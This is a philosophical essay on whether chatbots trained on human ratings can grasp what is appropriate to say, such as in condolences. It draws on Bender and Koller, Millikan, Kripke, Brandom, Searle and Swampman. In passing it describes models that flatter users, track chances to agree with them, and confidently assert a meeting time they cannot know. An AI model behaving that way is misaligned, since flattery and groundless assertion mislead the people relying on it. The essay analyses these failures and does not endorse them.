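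They also expected the octopus to manage small talk, because small talk has a mainly social function. Much condolence does too. If A telegraphed that her father had died, the octopus could send whatever B had sent when A's dog died, and that might be adequate. But the same message would be wrong if A had added that she was mostly relieved. An octopus that recognized this would have learned more than which messages resemble each other.

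One can also resist the argument by questioning its definition of meaning. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker means something only if she intends her hearer to respond in some way, intends him to recognize that intention, and intends his recognition to be part of why he responds. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that language models have no such nested intentions but denies that all language use needs them. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" doesn't have them either, and people who ask "How's it going?" are seldom trying to produce a belief. This seems right about the words, since a printed sympathy card means what it says although the card has no intentions. But nobody would call the card tactful, so showing that a chatbot's words have meaning doesn't yet show that anything in the chatbot is about the woman's father.

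Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to learners trained on form alone. They allow that a learner could pick up some meaning from richer data, such as dialogues marked with how well each utterance worked, which contain "a signal about the felicitous uses of forms". A rater's comparison is a signal of this kind, because the rater understood both replies and judged which one would suit a bereaved reader better. So the argument as it stands doesn't apply to a chatbot after preference training.

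The objection may not fully apply to a base model either. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing them run couldn't learn what the programs do. But they concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and that a model might learn meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognize them. Novels contain something similar, such as the scene where the sister hisses "Not now, Frank", and a developer doesn't have to point out these scenes to the model.

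### Function from a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them that way. They call this referential grounding and set two conditions for it.

For a state to represent a thing, it must first carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A language model is connected to the world only through the people who wrote its training text, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is also through other people, and they can still talk about uranium. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, which is a harder condition to meet. A representation must be capable of being wrong, and it can be wrong only if it has a function. Smoke has no such function, so smoke from a stage machine isn't an error, even though there is no fire.

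Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, and others explain what a thing is supposed to do by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist today because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, while the noise made no difference. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that function and fails at it. The same account covers representation. Some neurons in the visual cortex persisted because they carried information about edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion sets them off without an edge. Learning within a lifetime can also select for functions, as evolution does.

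Training also selects among a model's internal states. If raters reward accurate answers, the states that help produce those answers persist because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states have the function of representing facts, even in a model that often gets the facts wrong. They think the same arguably holds for states selected for helpfulness and harmlessness, since whether a reply helps or harms someone also depends on the world.

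They argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can do this by itself in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that represented each square as "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers edited the model's activations to flip a piece, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Ordinary conversation lacks such tidy rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to achieve less there.

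### Whether raters select for appropriateness or approval

If this account is right, what a state represents depends on why training kept it. It is then unclear again whether the state represents appropriateness or approval, because training kept a state that led to appropriate replies only if raters liked those replies.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. Its detector might represent food or merely small dark things. Millikan argues that it represents food, because only food kept the frog's ancestors alive. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's state seems to represent approval rather than aptness, because training didn't reinforce the state when it led to an apt reply that the rater disliked.

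But the same reasoning would imply that every inherited trait of the frog represents survival, since each had to be compatible with it, and nobody thinks that. The heart helped the frog survive by pumping blood, and the eye by detecting things. Approval plays roughly the same role in training as survival does in evolution, in that every state needs it. What a state represents depends on what it carried information about when it led to approval. If a state helped replies win comparisons because it registered that the reader was grieving, and raters preferred replies that suited a grieving reader, its function is to track grief. The same chatbot can easily contain another state that helped because it registered chances to agree with the user, and whose function is to track those chances.

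Training on raters' judgments can give a model states that track appropriateness, but only to the extent that raters approved of replies because they were appropriate. Where they approved of replies for their length, or because they couldn't see an earlier message, training selected for something else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat factual accuracy as the clearest case, but their argument may work better for tact. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar, and argues that RLHF rewards politeness to people and "indifference to truth-conditions". If the rater can't see the calendar either, her approval can't depend on when the meeting is. But to judge whether a reply is courteous, she mostly needs the conversation, which she may be able to see.

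In a blog post written after their paper appeared in a journal in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a model's states may have partly "alien" content, because the features that matter for reward needn't match human concepts. For example, a model might have a single state for deaths, redundancies and late parcels, because raters liked an apologetic opening in all three cases. That state would usually lead the model to write a suitable first sentence for the bereaved woman, but it wouldn't represent grief. Researchers could look for such a state by checking whether any state is just as active for the late parcel as for the father's death.

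A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that people also tune a machine's temperature controller until it works, and asked what the difference is. On the function theory there may be none at this level, and a well-tuned controller may represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, because they don't claim that having such states amounts to understanding. Neurons that represent edges, for example, don't understand edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding gets us if it isn't evidence of understanding. In the case of tact, it makes error possible, because a state with the function of tracking grief, unlike a mere correlation, can be wrong about whether this woman is grieving.

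The theory is contested. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but considers the problem unsolved. Still, Bender and Koller's argument doesn't show that a chatbot trained on human judgments lacks states about the world, and a leading theory of representation implies that it can have them. They have a better case about intent, because a state that represents the woman's grief isn't an intention to comfort her.

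### Kripke's puzzle about rules

To use language appropriately is to meet a standard, and Saul Kripke raised a famous doubt about whether anything in a person determines which standard she is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has added many numbers but never one as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

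x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit both operations, so if she meant quus, she should now say 5. She can't settle this by saying she was following an instruction, such as counting two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

The puzzle applies to manners too. Suppose everyone a girl has ever comforted had lost a relative. Her behaviour fits the rule "be gentle with the bereaved" just as well as it fits "be gentle with people who have lost relatives, and tease people who have lost friends".

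The obvious reply is that the girl's disposition to be gentle with someone who had lost a friend shows which rule she follows. Kripke answers that people have only finitely many dispositions, whereas addition covers infinitely many numbers, and that some of their dispositions are to make mistakes. Suppose the girl tends to make nervous jokes at hospital bedsides, though she cringes afterwards. If her dispositions set her standard, the jokes would be correct by that standard, as would anything else she was disposed to say. But the rule is meant to determine what she should say, which can differ from what she is disposed to say. Likewise, if a chatbot's standard were whatever it is disposed to write, a chatbot that flattered everyone would be meeting its standard.

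The puzzle applies to people as well as machines. A brain is also finite and has learned from finitely many examples, so if the puzzle shows that a chatbot follows no definite rule, it shows the same about the girl. Anyone who wants to use it against chatbots alone needs a solution that works for people but not for chatbots.

Kripke's solution, drawn from Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual. People say that a child means addition by "plus" once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. On this view, high agreement between chatbots and people counts in the chatbots' favour, but people must also be willing to treat chatbots as members of the practice who can be corrected.

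Millikan's 1990 solution uses her theory of function. A male hoverfly turns to intercept a passing female according to how her image moves across his eye. The rule he is supposed to conform to is the one that explains how his ancestors caught up with females, even if he misses or a gust knocks him off course, so he has a standard he can violate. The sceptic can object that his ancestors' finite successes would also fit odd rules. Millikan replies that an odd exception that never came up did nothing to produce those successes, so it isn't part of the explanation. Similarly, an exception for people who have lost friends did nothing to make raters prefer a chatbot's answers. If Millikan is right, selection by raters gives a chatbot a standard distinct from its behaviour, and a flattering chatbot may violate it.

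### Minding mistakes and answering for them

Still, the hoverfly isn't bothered when he misses. The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He later argued that following a standard takes a commitment to it. A chess player who finds two pieces on one square looks again, tries to work out what happened, and refuses to play on if nobody can put it right. Similarly, someone who sends a friend a letter of condolence and gets no reply may reread her copy, worry about one sentence, and call the friend.

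Models can do part of this. Some rework an answer when a user questions it, and they may detect a little of what goes on inside them. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) discusses experiments by Jack Lindsey in which models whose activations had been altered to contain a known concept could sometimes report it, though very unreliably. Checking and reporting don't establish that a model minds being wrong. More training in checking wouldn't establish it either, because it would produce the same behaviour whether or not the model minded.

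In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment that other people can hold the speaker to. If a registrar tells the woman that the office closes at five, she may rely on it, and the registrar owes her a justification or an apology if the office is shut at four. Speakers keep score of what each of them has committed to and is entitled to say. In a passage that Schlangen (2025) quoted in a keynote lecture, Brandom calls these commitments and entitlements "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community". Schlangen offers a test for commitments: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The consequences can be as mild as somebody's annoyance.

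Fenoglio applies this to chatbots, arguing that when a person talks to a language model, only people decide what counts as correct, bear responsibility, and determine whether the output counts for anything. The model holds no position in the practice, and Fenoglio says that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", so a more capable model is no closer to meeting it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

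This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but a poor test of whether someone has a sense of what is appropriate. An absolute monarch whom nobody dares to challenge faces no consequences when she is cruel to a widow, yet she may know that she has been cruel. Fenoglio could reply that the monarch learned the standard as a child, when people could still correct her. But then the requirement is that she was corrected in the past, not that she can be corrected now, and a chatbot has been corrected in the past too.

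Leighton distinguishes being responsive to norms from owning them. Speakers are responsive if they track norms, adjust to them and repair mistakes, and they own norms if they treat what they say as a commitment for which others can hold them to account. According to Leighton, language models are responsive to norms but do not own them. If the woman wants to know whether a chatbot can tell that she has had enough condolences, she is asking about responsiveness. Ownership matters when the chatbot gets this wrong and she wants an apology that somebody takes responsibility for.

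### Whether training is a sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They hold that models with only pretraining fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second.

That second verdict is defensible, even though preference training consists of people marking replies as worse and Leibo and colleagues' broad definition of a sanction might seem to cover a rater's choice. A sanction in their sense has to convey disapproval, and the rater conveys hers to the company. Training changes the model's parameters, but nothing in that procedure requires the model to represent that anyone disapproved. Similarly, a surgeon can change how a patient behaves by removing a tumour, without expressing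 disapproval.

When a user writes "That was a cold thing to say," the model can recognize the disapproval and adjust its next reply. But unless the chatbot has a memory that outlasts the conversation, the complaint won't affect its later behavior. When an aunt scolds her nephew at a funeral, he recognizes her disapproval and remembers it at the next one. An ordinary chatbot can recognize disapproval during a conversation, but lasting changes come from training, which usually involves different people. A chatbot that remembered the user's complaint and treated her differently from then on would come much closer to being open to sanction, although a critic who thinks a sanction has to hurt would not consider this enough.

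The requirement also depends on what assertion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts of assertion, which make norms essential to it, from descriptive accounts, which don't. If an assertion is the expression of a belief, sanctions aren't needed, but it matters whether a chatbot has beliefs. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the claim that chatbots can assert deserves to be taken seriously, but that the objections to it are weighty.

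Butlin and Viebahn also consider chatbots that make assertions on behalf of people, which suggests that the owner could answer for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether this is enough, because a commitment in speech is always tied to the particular speaker. If a chatbot falsely tells the woman, "I promise the registrar has your form," she can complain to the company about its product, but the company never gave her its word about the form. This gap is real and affects how far she should rely on the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot could tell that this was a bad moment for a breezy promise.

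### The causal powers of brains

People who say that understanding is biological may mean that it depends on what brains physically do, that it has to come from innate capacities that evolved, or that it needs a living body with something to lose. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others.

John Searle defended the first in 1980. He imagined an English speaker in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books, without understanding a word. A widow who wrote to the room might get a perfect letter of condolence from a man who didn't know that anyone had died. Searle argued that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, which isn't enough for understanding, so running a program isn't enough either. He thought brains understand because of their causal powers, and that a computer simulation of a brain doesn't have those powers, just as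 a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the books and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics think a second mind that understands Chinese might then be running on the man's brain without his knowing. The two sides have different intuitions about the case, and neither has an experiment that would persuade the other.

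Searle's positive claim is weaker than his thought experiment, because he never identified the causal powers that he said understanding requires. He allowed that some machines other than brains might have them. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked him to imagine a person's brain cells being replaced one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on talking just as before, but on Searle's view the words would at some point stop meaning anything to them. The comparison with storms also assumes that understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like addition, which it does. Nobody has shown which of these understanding resembles.

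So Searle may be right, but there is little reason to be confident of it. If he is right, training can't help, because it changes only the numbers in a program and his objection applies to every program.

### Swampman and the need for an evolved origin

Children are ready from an early age to find social rules, and evolution may have given them this readiness. Their inductive biases let them learn from far fewer examples, which is a reason to think a learner needs good biases. But it doesn't show that the biases must come from evolution, so it isn't enough to support some people's inference that a machine without an evolutionary past can't have a real sense of appropriateness.

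Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment tests whether origin matters in itself. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and greets Davidson's friends. If one of them has just lost her husband, it says what Davidson would have said. Davidson held that the copy doesn't recognize anyone, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them.

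Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a thought experiment about a "Swamp LLM". Engineers train one model in the normal way, then set a second model's parameters at random, and by an extraordinary coincidence these match the first model's exactly. Both models would respond to prompts in the same way, and researchers who read and altered their internal states would get identical results. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states aren't about anything, at least at first, because they have no history of selection and therefore no function.

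That is hard to believe, and anyone who answers Bender and Koller with the function theory has to accept it. But neither verdict on Swampman helps people who demand an evolved endowment. If he does have a sense of what to say to the widow, then such a sense doesn't depend on its origin, evolutionary or otherwise. If he doesn't, it is because he has no history of selection, and training gives a language model one. Defenders of the objection would have to explain why natural selection counts and selection by training doesn't.

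One possible explanation is that natural selection works through what is good or bad for the organism itself, whereas raters select for what pleases them. This difference leads to the claim about bodies and stakes.

### A living body with something to lose

Giving a language model a robot body doesn't by itself meet this objection. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps for a robot to carry out. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot adds nothing to what the model's words refer to, because nobody trained the model on whether the steps succeeded. The model RT-2 is different because its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into robot actions, so success in the physical world shaped its internal states. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

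People who think understanding requires a living body usually argue that food, injury and company matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. On this view, a robot that someone else charges and repairs has no more at stake than a chatbot. They say that someone to whom nothing has ever mattered can't understand what the woman has lost.

A stake in life could contribute to tact by helping someone know what matters to other people and by making her care. The first contribution is useful but seems replaceable. A doctor born unable to feel pain can learn what hurts her patients from what they tell her and how they react. Language models have evidently learned a great deal about people's reactions from text, since they predict ratings of appropriateness better than most people do.

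Caring is harder to replace, but people can have a sense of appropriateness without it. A swindler who wants a widow's money may find better words for her than her own son does. He knows what suits the occasion and has no concern for her at all. His lack of concern shows once he has the money and stops writing. Caring therefore affects whether people use their tact when there is nothing in it for them, and it would be a mistake to expect that constancy of a chatbot merely because it writes good letters. (The swindler does have a life of his own, so he doesn't prove that a being to which nothing matters could learn as much as he did.)

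This objection counts against the claim that a chatbot understands appropriateness as people do. The woman knows what it is like to lose somebody, and that knowledge would help her choose her words to a friend in the same position. If a model has no experiences, it lacks this knowledge, even if it can represent that grief hurts. Whether any machine could have experiences is a separate dispute, and a chatbot's fluency about grief is poor evidence either way, because it learned to write from people who had experienced grief.

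### What further training could supply

These objections ask for different things, and only some of them are things that training provides:

| What the critics say is missing | Could further training supply it? |
|---|---|
| A link between words and the world | Yes, if success in training depends on the world |
| States that track appropriateness more than approval | Partly, with better-informed judges |
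| A standard that is more than a disposition | Yes on Millikan's view; on Kripke's, only together with a community |
| Openness to sanction | Not alone; the chatbot also needs a lasting memory |
| A position of responsibility among speakers | No; people and institutions would have to grant it |
| The causal powers of a brain | No; this would take a different kind of machine |
| An evolved origin | No, but there is little reason to require one |
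| A life in which things matter | Probably not, since training can produce the behaviour without it |

For the second row, developers could ask the people who received the letters. Six months after the funeral, the woman could say which messages had helped and which had grated. Unlike a rater, she knows her own situation, and flattery would appeal to her less by then. A model trained on many such judgments would have succeeded in training only by tracking what suited the recipient, so under the function theory there would be a stronger case that its states represent appropriateness.
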